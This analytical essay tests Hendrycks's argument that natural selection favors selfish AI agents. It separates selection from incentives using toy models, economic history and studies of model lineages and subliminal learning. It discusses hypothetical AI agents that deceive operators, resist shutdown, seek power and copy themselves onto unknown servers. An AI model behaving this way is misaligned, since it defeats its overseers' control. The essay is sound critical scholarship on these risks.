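# The argument that natural selection favors selfish AI agents, tested premise by premise as an incentive argument

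## The 2023 argument and its eight premises

Dan Hendrycks, a computer scientist who directs the non-profit Center for AI Safety, argued in March 2023 that natural selection favors selfish AI agents. He made the argument in "Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans", which he revised that July. An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal, such as planning and booking a trip, over many steps and with some freedom to choose its actions. Hendrycks expects companies and armed forces to compete by using such agents. He argues that the agents that gain the most influence through this competition will tend to deceive people, gather power and resist shutdown. He calls these tendencies selfishness, and he thinks that selfish agents more intelligent than people could cause humanity to lose control of its future.

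Earlier arguments for AI catastrophe mostly concerned one very capable system. In one version, a flaw in training leaves the system with a goal that its makers never intended. In another, known as instrumental convergence, almost any goal gives a system reason to keep itself running and to collect resources. Hendrycks thought that such accounts relied too heavily on particular failures. On the Future of Life Institute's podcast, he described his paper as an attempt to point at "robust processes" that shape AI development. The process he has in mind is evolution, which acts on a population of agents rather than on a single system.

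In the paper, Hendrycks tells what he calls a less optimistic story. Companies customize agents much like today's for separate jobs, such as designing cars, fixing software, and marketing. They also limit what the agents may do, some less strictly than others. Months go by without a mistake, so managers stop checking the work. They give the agents vaguer and larger tasks, then bank accounts and authority over staff. Firms that hold back lose ground to competitors. Agents that mislead people or make themselves hard to remove do well under these conditions, and companies end up with more of them. Eventually AIs build the next AIs faster than people can follow.

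*The Darwinian Argument for Worrying About AI* (Hendrycks, 2023), written for a general audience, reduces the story to one chief executive and one assistant. The assistant starts by drafting emails and ends up running the company, while the executive keeps the title.

Three parties make choices in these stories. The developer builds the model, the deployer puts it to work in a product or an organization, and the user is the person it serves. If an insurer licenses a model from a developer to answer customers' claims, the insurer is the deployer and the customer is the user. Hendrycks mostly writes of "humans" or "companies", which obscures the difference between them, since an insurer may be happy with an agent that its customers would never have picked.

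### Natural selection in three conditions

In 1970, the evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin stated three conditions for natural selection in a population. Individuals must differ (variation). Later individuals must resemble earlier ones (retention). Some kinds must become more common than others because of how they differ, which Hendrycks calls differential fitness, or more plainly, "differential spread".

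Lions, one of Hendrycks's own examples, meet all three. A lioness with young cubs is less ready to mate. Some males kill cubs that other males fathered, and the mother then mates again sooner. If males differ in this tendency, sons take after their fathers, and killers leave more surviving sons, the tendency spreads even if no lion understands why.

The Price equation, which Hendrycks cites in support of the three conditions, puts the same thing in symbols:

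Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) / w̄ + E(w·Δz) / w̄

Here z is the trait (1 for a male that kills cubs, 0 for one that does not), w is the number of sons he leaves, and a bar marks an average. The left side is the change in the average trait from one generation to the next. The first term on the right is positive when males with the trait leave more sons. The second depends on Δz, the difference in the trait between a father and his sons. In an invented example, half the males are killers and leave three sons each, and the other half leave two each. If sons copy their fathers exactly, the second term is zero, the first is 0.25 / 2.5 = 0.1, and the share of killers rises from 50 to 60 percent. If there is no retention, meaning that sons are no more like their own fathers than like anyone else's, the second term is −0.1, which cancels the first, and the share stays at 50 percent.

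The equation doesn't refer to genes, so Hendrycks applies it to browsers, ideas and AI agents. In an appendix, he follows the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith in giving a stricter version of the conditions, in which the trait itself must help cause the difference in spread. The stricter version matters for AI because a bad trait may become common only by accompanying a useful one. Selection for the useful trait is then poor evidence of how the bad one affects the agent.

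Hendrycks does not go on to build a model of competing AI agents. The economist Tyler Cowen complained about this almost at once in *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?* (Marginal Revolution, 2023). He pointed out that evolutionary biology and economics are both full of formal models and wondered why Hendrycks had reached such extreme conclusions without one. The complaint is fair, because the Price equation describes change in any population, but the other premises have to establish which traits of an AI agent will be associated with wide adoption.

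### Two meanings of "selfish"

Hendrycks defines selfish behavior as behavior that increases the spread of an agent's own information, often at the expense of others. It can be egoistic, when the agent favors itself, or nepotistic, when it favors others that carry similar information. This differs from everyday speech, where a selfish agent puts its own continued existence or gain above the interests of others, including the person it works for. Hendrycks's definition doesn't depend on intent, so when an AI automates a task and a worker loses a job, he counts that as selfish behavior even if the AI doesn't know what a human is.

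This definition is broad. Hendrycks's examples include AIs so charming that people protest when someone proposes to delete them, and AIs that help engineers build better but less intelligible successors. Even a perfectly obedient agent can qualify. If a deployer orders it to replace two hundred clerks, and it does their work so well that other firms buy copies, it has spread at the clerks' expense.

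The conclusion "the most influential agents will be selfish" therefore has a weak reading and a strong one. The weak reading comes close to saying that the agents that spread will be those that tend to spread, and that their spread will often leave someone worse off. Most people would grant that about any successful technology. On the strong reading, which is the alarming one, agents work against the people who run them, and this claim needs further support. Hendrycks partly recognizes the gap, writing that the danger becomes especially great if AIs *intend* to act selfishly. He also says in the appendix that selfishness in his sense does not entail self-preservation or power-seeking, because an agent may spread its information better by giving up power to its offspring or by sacrificing itself for others like it. Claims about those two traits therefore need their own evidence.

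### The eight premises

Hendrycks argues that evolution by natural selection gives rise to selfish behavior, and that natural selection may be a dominant force in AI development. Each part of this argument combines claims that could be true or false separately. The following list reconstructs the argument with those claims separated, using numbering that is not his.

- P1. Agents will differ from one another. Firms, armies and private users want different things, so Hendrycks expects many agents and not one dominant system.
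- P2. Later agents will resemble earlier ones, because developers copy, modify and imitate what already works. Even a model trained from scratch reuses old designs and data.
- P3. Some kinds of agent will spread more than others because of how they differ.
- P4. Selection of this sort tends to produce selfishness, and what restrains selfishness in nature (kinship and returned favors, for instance) will not protect humans.
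- P5. Competition makes firms and states weaken safeguards and hand decisions to AI.
- P6. Agents with weaker constraints outperform agents with stronger ones. An agent with the rule "don't get caught breaking the law" has more options than one with the rule "never break the law".
- P7. People adopt deceptive agents, and deception helps those agents to escape correction.
- P8. Agents that preserve themselves and seek power persist, and AIs eventually shape their own successors.
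- Conclusion: the most influential agents will be selfish.

P1 to P3 are Lewontin's conditions applied to AI, and they are easy to satisfy. Hendrycks lists car designs, legal systems and musical genres among the things that meet them, and he does not claim that all of these threaten people. He thinks AI agents differ because they can act on the world, could exist without people, and compete with people directly.

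He nevertheless puts a lot of weight on the fact of selection. He writes that evolution is assured once the basic conditions hold, so the remaining question is how intense the pressure will be. He expects it to be high if agents adapt quickly, if there are many varied agents, or if economic and international competition is fierce. But the direction of the pressure is also an open question, since strong selection can favor docility, as it can in dogs. The argument has to establish the direction through the claim that selection tends toward selfishness (P4) and the claims about which agents do well (P6 to P8).

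Hendrycks also uses his claims about which agents do well for two purposes, which makes the claims easy to misjudge. An objection to one use does not necessarily apply to the other. He cites self-preservation and power-seeking as traits that would help an agent spread, to show that agents will vary in fitness at all. He then uses the same traits to describe the danger. Deception appears partly as a way for agents to win adoption by only seeming useful, and partly as a reason why safety training may fail to remove selfish agents.

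Hendrycks's confidence also varies. He writes in the paper's outline that evolutionary forces "could" give the most influential agents selfish tendencies, and in its conclusion that AIs "will likely" be selfish. In lecture slides with the paper's title, *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, he says without qualification that advanced AIs will be selfish because natural selection will dominate. The conclusion in the list above follows the firmer wording, since the "could" version depends so little on the premises that they would hardly need examining.

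### Selection and incentives in the same sentence

Each premise can be tested by asking whether it needs inheritance and differential spread, or only people who act on what they want. Hendrycks switches between these two kinds of explanation, usually without saying so. He writes that natural selection "creates incentives" for agents to act against human interests, and that competition "incentivizes" both humans to give up control and AIs to develop selfish traits.

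Incentives and selection are different processes. A manager has an incentive to automate when she can see that it will save money, and she can act on it immediately. The lions in the example above have no incentive to spread their genes. They behave as they do because their ancestors' behavior left more descendants. Either process could lead an AI agent to deceive. The agent might work out that deceiving its operator serves its goal, or it might come from a line of models that developers kept because they made a good impression. When Hendrycks writes that evolution incentivizes deception, he could mean either process.

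His examples outside AI are also presented as evolution but explained by incentives. He presents Internet Explorer's loss to Chrome as evolution beyond biology, and it meets Lewontin's conditions because browsers differed, later versions resembled earlier ones, and some spread further. But he explains the loss by saying that users met errors and broken pages in Internet Explorer and stopped using it. Users wanted pages that loaded, and that is enough to predict the result without evolutionary theory.

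In the appendix, Hendrycks defends his refusal to separate natural from artificial selection by arguing that people's choices are heavily constrained in practice. In his view, a firm that picks the more competitive agent over the safer one is acting on behalf of competition, so nearly all industrial AI development already proceeds by natural selection. Critics such as Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, use the term "domestication" for selection through the choices of people with foresight.

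I would not call the defense wrong, exactly, if a first-person verdict were in order; as a definition it is permissible.

But if the definition counts every purchase as natural selection, proving that selection occurs no longer gives any reason to expect traits that the buyers do not want.

When Hendrycks speaks less formally, he argues mainly from incentives. He later took a position at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, although his center's newsletter had warned that a new Musk venture would intensify competition. He told TIME that the warning still stood and that competitive pressures were "the largest risk factor", a claim that could be true even if nothing about AI is Darwinian.

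### Later versions

Hendrycks restated the argument within months, with Mantas Mazeika and Thomas Woodside, in "An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks" (2023). The paper first describes military and corporate AI races in terms of what generals and executives stand to lose by holding back. It does not "re-frame" the pattern as the result of evolutionary dynamics until section 3.3. That section repeats Lewontin's conditions, the broad sense of selfishness and the comparison between the two rules about breaking the law. It also adds a blunter claim, that humans have only nominal influence over which AIs get selected.

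The 2024 textbook *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society* separates the two kinds of explanation more. It uses game theory to explain AI races and covers evolution in its own section of the same chapter. In the security dilemma, one of the game theory examples, two peaceful countries each build up their forces because they fear falling behind the other. That reasoning doesn't require one generation of weapons to inherit anything from the last. In the section on evolution, according to the online summary, AI Safety Book's *Evolutionary Pressures*, the default expectation is still "selfish" AI systems, and the three conditions are unchanged.

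The textbook summary changes two details. The paper says that selfish behavior spreads an agent's information, often at others' expense, while the summary drops "often" and so makes harm to others part of the definition. The summary also gives a shorter reason for expecting selfishness: altruism toward relatives can benefit organisms, but selection among AIs acts on information, where no similar mechanism exists. In 2023 Hendrycks kept this information-centered view mostly in the appendix and argued against the sources of altruism one at a time. None of the later versions withdraws the argument.

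The 2023 paper still draws replies. Maarten Boudry, one of the two philosophers behind the domestication objection, called it "seminal" in Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), but maintained that its conclusion does not follow. He was responding to a new paper in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* by Viktor Müller, Luc Steels and Eörs Szathmáry, who think that AI capable of evolving might become dangerous well before it reaches human-level intelligence.

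## How to tell whether a premise depends on selection or on incentives

A market in which customers knowingly pick the AI agents they like meets Lewontin's three conditions, and so would a population of agents that multiplied despite everyone's efforts to stop them. The conditions therefore don't show which situation a premise describes. The following questions help to tell the two apart. Each concerns a trait that the premise predicts will become more common, such as a readiness to break rules.

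1. Would the trait still become more common if no agent gained or lost ground and people only changed their designs?
2. Would it still become more common if every chooser saw the trait and disliked it?
3. Does the prediction use inheritance over several generations, or one round of choices?

One test of whether a premise depends on selection is to imagine that every deployer keeps the agents it has but can rewrite their instructions. If the predicted trait still spreads, people's reasons for rewriting explain it, and the prediction does not need natural selection. For example, a bank that finds its loan agent too slow can remove a checking step. If a thousand banks do the same, loan agents in general become less careful, even though no agent has replaced another.

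A trait counts as disliked only if the choosers dislike it enough to pick a different agent. The choosers are the people who decide which agents run and in what numbers, usually developers and deployers and sometimes users. An insurer that knows its agent is curt with callers, but keeps it because it is cheap, has accepted the curtness. The callers' dislike doesn't count if they have no say in which agent runs. If the agent talks them out of valid claims and the insurer is pleased with the savings, the trait spreads because a chooser wants it, even though it harms the callers.

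Inheritance matters to a prediction mainly when small differences add up. Suppose a developer tests many variants of an agent and keeps the one that testers find most thorough, which happens to give answers 2 percent longer than the average. If each new batch of variants starts from the last winner and the same thing happens every time, answers will be about 2.2 times as long after forty rounds (1.02^40), although no tester ever asked for length. If every round started from the original agent instead, the winner's answers would always be only about 2 percent longer.

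### Wanted, unseen and self-spreading traits

A wanted trait, such as speed, spreads because the people who choose the agent want it. They would add it to agents they already have, they would stop adding it if they came to dislike it, and one round of their choices is enough to predict its spread. A premise about a wanted trait is an incentive argument, meaning that it derives the outcome from what the people involved want, know and can do.

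An unseen by-product spreads because choosers want something that comes with it and do not notice the trait. Suppose the insurer chooses agents by how quickly they finish calls, and the quickest ones save time by falsely telling callers that they cannot appeal. The managers see the call times but never hear the calls. If they listened and disliked what they heard, they would choose differently. Selection may or may not matter here. A manager can end up with an agent that makes the false statements after picking once from a list of five, and she might also get them by ordering her existing agent to keep calls short. By contrast, the ever longer answers in the testing example depend on inheritance.

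A self-spreading trait makes an agent more common through the agent's own actions, whatever choosers want. An agent that starts extra copies of itself on servers its operator doesn't know about would have such a trait. Hendrycks's more alarming passages depend on traits of this kind, which spread against the wishes of the people nominally in charge. The trait may first appear without inheritance, since a single agent could work out that extra copies would help it finish a task. Inheritance would then explain why its successors do the same.

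Telling the choosers about a trait and watching what they do can show whether they want it or whether it is a by-product they hadn't noticed. If the insurer's managers hear the recordings and keep the agent, they want what it does or at least tolerate it.

### One hundred agents

Suppose firms have deployed 100 agents, 20 of them with lax constraints. Only these 20 are allowed to skip a legal check when a deal is urgent. The share of lax agents could grow in several ways.

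In case A, no one edits an agent, but customers find the lax ones profitable and expand their use by 20 percent a quarter. After four quarters, the 20 lax agents have grown to about 41 while the strict agents remain at 80, so the lax share has risen from 20 percent to 34 percent.

In case B, no agent gains or loses customers, but each quarter 10 percent of the firms that still have strict agents loosen them for profit. The number of strict agents falls from 80 to 72, then to 64.8, 58.3 and 52.5. After four quarters, the total is still 100 and the lax share is 47.5 percent.

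Case C has the same numbers as case A, but the lax agents copy themselves and no customer orders the new ones.

The lax share rises most in case B, where no agent outcompetes any other, so the rapid spread of a bad trait is not by itself evidence of natural selection. In the Price equation, the change in A comes entirely from the first term and the change in B entirely from the second.

A and C have the same number of agents in every quarter, so an observer could not tell them apart by counting. She would have to find out who started the new copies, perhaps from purchase orders and server logs. This matters because customers who turned against lax agents would end the growth in A by no longer ordering them, but could not end it that way in C, where the copies are made without orders.

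Case A also meets all three of Lewontin's conditions, yet all 21.5 additional agents exist because customers decided to pay for them. Selection and incentives both explain Case A, which is an example of what Boudry and Friederich call domestication. But the evolutionary explanation would fit just as well if customers had preferred strict agents. If they expanded the strict agents by 20 percent a quarter, all three conditions would still hold and the lax share would fall from 20 to 11 percent.

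In a related point on Marginal Revolution, Tyler Cowen wrote that any model of Hendrycks's argument should reflect that people, at least in the early days, will reproduce and recommend the AIs that please them. He wasn't sure what this would lead to over time, but he doubted that everyone wants ruthless assistants and said he doesn't. In the example, his point bears on which agents get the 20 percent.

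Case B could also be described as selection. If firms loosen their agents by copying a lax rival's settings, someone who counts settings rather than agents will find that the lax settings spread more than others. Hendrycks would allow this, because he treats imitation as a form of retention. This way of counting seems fine as long as no one mistakes the count for a new cause. The firms still copy the settings because they want the profit. Anyone who claims that selection is at work should still specify whether copies of an agent, settings or whole firms are spreading.

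### What would stop the spread

The cases call for different remedies. Two possible remedies are a rule against changing an agent's constraints after deployment and a fine that takes away any extra profit a lax agent earns.

| Case | Who makes lax agents more common | Lax share after a year | With designs frozen | With the commercial gain removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Customers, by expanding them | 34% | 34% | 20% |
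| B | Firms, by loosening strict agents | 47.5% | 20% | 20% |
| C | The lax agents, by copying themselves | 34% | 34% | 34% |

Freezing designs stops only B. Removing the commercial gain stops A and B, because in both cases people act for profit, but it does not stop C. To stop C, someone has to limit what the agents can do, for instance by denying them access to spare servers, or find the copies and delete them fast enough. If the lax agents increase by 20 percent each quarter and operators then delete a fraction d of them, their number is multiplied by 1.2 × (1 − d). It falls only if d is greater than one sixth, or about 17 percent. If operators dislike the agents but find and delete only one in ten each quarter, the number keeps rising.

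A trait that operators dislike can still spread by itself where they keep poor records of which agents are running, and fail to spread where they keep good ones. Whether it spreads depends on the setting as well as the agent, so showing that an agent *can* copy itself does not establish that such agents will become common.

Actual markets would probably combine selection and incentives. If customers expand lax agents by 20 percent a quarter while 10 percent of the remaining strict agents become lax, the lax share reaches 60 percent after a year. If a regulator freezes designs at the start of that year, the share reaches 34 percent instead. The regulator may think the policy has half failed, but the freeze has fully stopped strict agents from becoming lax, and the remaining growth comes from customers expanding the lax ones, which the policy didn't restrict.

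When the trait is an unseen by-product, telling customers about it might be enough. Suppose the customers in case A know that certain agents close more deals, but not that these agents skip legal checks. If they would be content to have the checks skipped, telling them would fail and a fine would be the better remedy.

### Economists and the survival of firms

Economists argued about the same distinction in the 1950s, with firms in place of AI agents. In 1939, Robert Hall and Charles Hitch had argued that businessmen set prices by a rule of thumb that starts from full costs, rather than by the marginal analysis in economics textbooks. Levallois (2008), in *One Analogy Can Hide Another*, describes the long controversy that followed. If businessmen did not calculate as the theory assumed, it was unclear why anyone should trust the theory's predictions.

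Armen Alchian (1950), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, answered that the predictions could hold even if no businessman made the calculations. He argued that "maximize profits" is not usable advice under uncertainty, because each action has a range of possible outcomes and nobody knows which one will occur. But a firm needs only some profit, not the maximum, to survive, and firms that make losses disappear whatever their owners were thinking.

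He illustrated this with thousands of travelers who leave Chicago on roads picked at random. Only one road has gasoline stations. An economist who knows which one can predict where people will still be driving later, though none of the travelers planned anything. If someone moves the gasoline to another road, the traffic pattern changes without any driver changing course.

Alchian's example about wages is closer to the 100 agents. Suppose wages rise, and every businessman tells an interviewer that he has not adjusted his labor force. Firms that already used less labor relative to capital now have lower costs than their rivals, so more of them survive, and the average firm comes to use less labor even though no firm has changed. Economists would predict the same result if every firm had adjusted on purpose. Adjustment on purpose corresponds to case B, and the survival of firms that happened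 to suit the new wages resembles case A. Alchian concluded that "individual motivation and foresight, while sufficient, are not necessary."

Interviews with AI companies cannot settle the question. Every company could truthfully say that it has never loosened an agent's constraints, and the share of lax agents could still be rising because the companies that were lax from the start are growing. An analyst who looked only for policy changes would miss this increase, so thinking in terms of selection has a real advantage here.

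Alchian also argued that a firm's long life might be luck, and that one can't tell without knowing how many firms started. He borrowed an example from the mathematician Émile Borel, in which two million Parisians pair off to toss coins, and each pair plays until the first winner loses the lead. At one toss a second, eight hours a day, about a hundred pairs would still be playing after ten years. Similarly, an AI agent's years in service are weak evidence that any particular trait kept it there.

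Alchian did not deny that businessmen have purposes. He started with random behavior, then added people who imitate success and learn by trial and error. He compared imitation to heredity, innovation to mutation, and positive profits to natural selection. He noted that some firms innovate by accident when they copy a rival badly and pick up a helpful feature, which others then copy. An unseen by-product could spread similarly among AI agents if developers who imitate a successful agent cannot tell which of its features made it successful.

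He also distinguished the chance that someone tries a kind of behavior from the chance that it survives once tried. Hendrycks tends to conflate the two in his argument. For AI agents, the first chance depends largely on what developers choose to build. A ruthless agent might do very well in the market and still be rare because few people make one.

### Penrose's reply

Edith Penrose, an economist then at Johns Hopkins University, attacked this way of thinking in "Biological Analogies in the Theory of the Firm" (1952). Levallois's *Why were biological analogies in economics "a bad thing"?* sets out her argument. She did not object to analogies that only enliven a dull explanation. But if an analogy is meant to explain something, the two processes must have enough in common that explaining one at least partly explains the other. She thought that firms and organisms failed this test, since firms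 grow and change through deliberate decisions, above all in the search for profit.

Alchian replied in 1953 that his references to biology had been "merely expository". Penrose answered by quoting Alchian's original paper, which said that the approach "embodies the principles of biological evolution and natural selection". Hendrycks can't use Alchian's defense, because he holds that Lewontin's conditions apply literally to AI agents. He therefore avoids the complaint that he relies on a loose analogy, but not Penrose's complaint about human decisions, since Lewontin's conditions can hold, as in case A, while those decisions determine everything of interest.

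Penrose also worried about the political effect. She wrote that leaving the growth of firms to laws of nature gives it an "aura of 'naturalness'" and draws attention away from ethics and public policy. She cited a remark that the historian Richard Hofstadter had attributed to John D. Rockefeller, though Levallois notes that Rockefeller's son made it. The son compared the growth of a large business to the American Beauty rose, which reaches its splendor only through the sacrifice of the early buds around it. He called this a law of nature, but a gardener chooses which buds to cut.

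The blog post *Economics and Biology* (2020) quotes a warning that sweeping analogies can frame a problem in a way that hides significant matters. With AI agents, the analogy may hide the power of customers, courts and regulators to change what is profitable. The travelers in Alchian's example could not change where the gasoline was, but a legislature can change deployers' incentives by making them liable for their agents' crimes.

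Gojon (2023) agrees with Alchian that profit maximization is unrealistic, but objects that Alchian rested his whole theory on the profit-and-loss mechanism. Gojon argues that this mechanism itself depends on how people decide what to do. The objection is sound for case A, because the "environment" that favors lax agents there consists of customers with money and preferences. It has less force against Alchian's wage example, in which a change in costs sorts the firms whether or not anyone intended it to.

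Alchian and Penrose together support asking about both designs and dislike. Alchian showed that a population can change even when none of its members do. Penrose insisted that this doesn't justify ignoring what people want when their wants drive the change.

### When survival shapes what people want

The best objection to the method is that selection can shape what people want. A manager may want a lax agent because the firms whose managers wanted strict ones have gone out of business. Calling laxness a wanted trait would then be correct but shallow, since selection among firms would have produced the want.

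The economist Milton Friedman used a similar argument in 1953 to defend the assumption that firms maximize profit. He argued that firms that don't act in a profit-maximizing way tend to lose resources, whatever their owners intend. In *Competition as an evolutionary process*, Vromen maintains that if Friedman was describing real behavior at all, he was relying on this belief about selection in competitive markets, not on a belief that the profit motive overrides all others. Penrose later took such ideas more seriously. Late in life she told the economist Geoffrey Hodgson that she had revised her opinion, and by his account, which Levallois cites, she did not take human deliberation for granted.

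The objection could be right about AI, but it is a claim about firms, so it needs evidence about them. First, AI companies would have to differ in how much they value safeguards, and those differences would have to outlast changes in staff and executives. Second, the companies that value safeguards more would have to shrink or close more often because of the safeguards, not because they had less money or weaker models. Third, most of the change in the industry would have to come from companies growing, shrinking, opening and closing, rather than from companies changing how much they value safeguards.

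Suppose that four of ten companies are lax and that three years later six are. This change would fit the objection if two strict companies closed and two lax ones took their place. It would not fit if two strict companies switched policy because they feared losing customers, since fear of a loss is an incentive and can work before any company has failed. If they switched by copying the most successful lax companies, the case would be mixed, and it would matter whether the managers had come to value safeguards less or had only concluded that they couldn't afford them. With only ten companies, two closures would be poor evidence because they could be due to chance, as Borel's coin-tossers illustrate.

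The answer matters in practice, even though a fine on lax agents could work either way. If managers choose laxness simply because they prefer it, someone might persuade them to stop, one company at a time. If the market removes companies whose managers can be persuaded, persuasion will mostly decide which companies disappear, and only a rule that binds all of them will help.

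## Variation, retention and differential spread among AI agents

Hendrycks's first three premises apply Lewontin's conditions to AI: agents will differ (P1), later agents will resemble earlier ones (P2), and their differences will cause some kinds to spread more than others (P3). All three are probably true. But Boudry and Friederich point out that a population can meet these conditions whether its differences arise by accident or by design, and whether a person or a blind process determines which variants multiply. How much the premises support the larger argument therefore depends on who or what brings about each condition.

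### Variation

Hendrycks doubts that one system will go overnight from incompetent to mastering everything. He thinks it more likely that many agents will improve gradually, as they do now, partly because several agents can work in parallel. Groups will also adapt agents to their different needs. Someone who wants a personal assistant, for example, will fine-tune a general model by training it further on a smaller set of examples.

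He adds that a field sown with several kinds of seed is less likely to fail because of one disease, and that a varied group often decides better than a single expert. He cites Condorcet's jury theorem for the second point. If three agents each answer correctly 80 percent of the time and make their mistakes independently, a majority vote is right about 90 percent of the time (0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.896). If the three are copies that make the same mistakes, voting adds nothing. A bank that understands this has a reason to buy agents from different developers.

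But these benefits produce variety only if someone acts on them. The farmer sows mixed seed because he foresees the disease. If every bank buys the same cheap agent, they may all fail together, but that danger does not by itself create a second kind of agent. P1 is therefore an incentive argument, and a fairly good one.

Developers have already produced many variants of AI models. For *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) collected records of 1.86 million models from Hugging Face, a website where developers publish models that others can download and modify. One IBM language model, Granite 3.1, had 146 recorded descendants in a family tree spanning five generations. Only five of its eighteen direct offspring were fine-tunes. The others were quantizations, which store the model's numbers less precisely so that it runs on cheaper hardware. Developers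 usually want a quantized copy to behave like the original, so a count of models exaggerates the variety in behavior.

Hendrycks's argument also requires agents to vary in the traits he worries about, such as honesty. A tax agent and an advertising agent can differ in everything they know and be equally honest. He cites Fisher's fundamental theorem, a result in population genetics, for the claim that populations adapt at a rate proportional to their variation. The theorem applies to heritable variation in fitness, so a thousand agents that differ only in tone will not adapt faster if nobody chooses agents by tone. His stronger point is that some companies will give their agents weaker rules than others. That would produce differences in the relevant traits, though again because deployers decide on them.

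### Retention

Hendrycks calls the retention condition "straightforwardly satisfied". Developers copy, modify and reuse what already works, and agents may come to imitate other agents or design their own successors. He adds that retention doesn't require reproduction, because the Price equation requires only similarity between one iteration and the next.

This misdescribes the equation, which also holds for a population without retention and so cannot justify the retention condition. If offspring consistently differ from their parents in one direction, that change can outweigh the effect of some members leaving more descendants than others. Hendrycks asks only for "non-zero retention", which a population can have even when selection explains very little about the direction in which it changes.

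Laufer and colleagues linked each fine-tuned model on Hugging Face to its parent and compared models by their metadata, a short structured record of details such as license, task and language. They compared these records somewhat as biologists compare DNA, measuring how many terms two records shared and giving more weight to rare terms. Models in the same family resembled one another more than random pairs did, which is evidence of retention. But models fine-tuned from the same parent resembled each other more than they resembled the parent.

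Random mutation would produce the opposite pattern. If a parent has 100 traits and each child randomly changes ten of them, a child shares 90 traits with its parent, while two siblings share only about 81. Siblings can resemble each other more than their parent only if they tend to change in the same ways. Laufer and colleagues conclude that mutations among models are fast and directed. Some of the similarity between siblings may come from record-keeping, since a fine-tune's metadata includes a tag naming the model it came from, which siblings share and their parent lacks.

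The direction of change is clearer in single traits. The license changed in about 15 percent of 320,065 recorded inheritances. Laufer and colleagues looked for the ordering of the twenty most common licenses that best fit these changes, and 84 percent of the changes ran the same way along it, broadly from restrictive and commercial licenses toward more open ones. Some of these changes may have broken the parent's terms. Google's Gemma license requires anyone who passes on a derivative to include the same agreement, but the two licenses that most often replaced it have no such rule. Documentation also changed in one direction, as a parent's model card, the page that describes the model, was on average about twice as long as its child's.

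Laufer and colleagues suggest that environmental pressures, such as the market and the habits of open-source developers, explain these trends. But each change happened between a parent model and its child, and would have happened even if all models had left the same number of descendants. The changes resemble case B among the hundred agents, where firms loosened the agents they already had. A developer drops a restrictive license because she wants fewer restrictions. Openly licensed models might also leave more descendants, but we can't tell from the figures on license changes.

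The records also show that retention differs by trait. The license stayed the same about 85 percent of the time and the task about 77 percent. These rates do not show how well honesty or obedience survives fine-tuning, because metadata contains what developers report about a model and little about how it behaves. A developer could keep an architecture for ten years and retrain the model to behave differently with every release. P2 is clearly true of architectures and data, but the later premises depend on its being true of dispositions, for which the evidence is much weaker.

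Lineages also have to be long for small changes to add up. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) gives a rough indication of their length by dividing Hugging Face downloads according to how developers derived the models. Supervised fine-tunes received 21 percent of downloads, models with continued pretraining 16 percent, and quantizations 4 percent. Only 7 percent went to systems with two or more rounds of derivation, so most of what people download is close to a base model. Base models have longer histories inside the companies that make them, which download data don't show, and developers handle each step there.

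### A trait that developers did not choose to pass on

Hendrycks wrote in 2023 that agents might pass on selfish behavior by creating training data for their successors. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported an effect of this general kind, which they called subliminal learning. The effect matters here because a developer could examine all the training data and still not see the trait.

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) repeat the subliminal learning experiment in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. They instruct a "teacher" model to love cats, then ask it to continue sequences of three-digit numbers. They discard any answer that contains something other than numbers and separators, and train a "student" model on the rest without showing it the instruction about cats. After training, the student names cats as its favorite animal more often than before.

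The effect seems to come from the digits themselves. A model told to love cats chooses slightly different numbers from one that isn't. The effect disappeared when other researchers hid, during training, the positions where teacher and student would have predicted different digits. According to Nief and colleagues, the student learns to reproduce the teacher's numbers partly by acquiring the bias that shaped them.

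Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models, and also in Qwen, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Nief and colleagues wanted to know when it occurs, so they varied the method of training. They mostly used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a common and cheap way to fine-tune. LoRA leaves the original weights W₀ alone and adds a correction:

W = W₀ + (α/r)·BA

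Here B and A are small matrices, the rank r limits how complex the correction can be, and α scales it. For a 1,000 × 1,000 weight matrix, full fine-tuning adjusts a million numbers, while LoRA at rank 8 adjusts 16,000.

For each dataset, Nief and colleagues generated 10,000 number sequences and tested the student with 50 questions, each asked 100 times. Before training, the Qwen model mentioned wolves in 8.9 percent of answers. After training on numbers from a teacher with a preference for wolves, it mentioned them in 50.4 percent of answers at rank 32, but in 1.0 percent at rank 2 and 10.3 percent at rank 512. The best rank differed between animals, and a preference for dolphins did not transfer at any rank. The effect disappeared with full fine-tuning.

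The opening instructions mattered as much as the rank. The rank-32 student had been trained with a standard line telling it that it was Qwen. When Nief and colleagues removed that line for the test, the student mentioned wolves in only 12.9 percent of answers. A rank-8 student trained and tested with a line calling it ChatGPT reached 97.9 percent, then fell to 0.9 percent when the test line called it Qwen. In another test, on cats and eagles, switching on the learned correction only at the word "Qwen" restored most of the effect.

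Nief and colleagues conclude that subliminal learning is a fragile artifact and an unstable channel for behavior. That seems right for the open models they tested, but their results may not settle whether it holds for OpenAI's models, because OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works. An artifact of LoRA can still affect many products, since many developers use LoRA. However, deployers usually write their own opening instructions, which would often remove the match that the effect depends on.

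A trait can therefore pass from one model to another without anyone choosing it, so P2 doesn't depend entirely on what developers want. But this kind of transfer is a weak basis for evolution over many generations. If a trait had an even chance of surviving each transfer, it would survive five in a row about 3 percent of the time. Selection could offset these losses if the trait helped its carriers spread, but a fondness for wolves presumably doesn't. To persist, a harmful trait passed on this way would need to help its carriers spread or accompany something that buyers want.

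### Differential spread

For P3, Hendrycks argues that people will adopt agents that are more accurate, efficient or adaptable, and compares agents to other products. A supplier keeps improving a product that sells, and rivals imitate it, as TikTok's competitors did with short video clips. Boudry and Friederich agree that ordinary goods meet all of Lewontin's conditions. Consumers buy some products and ignore others, so product lines disappear or give rise to successors.

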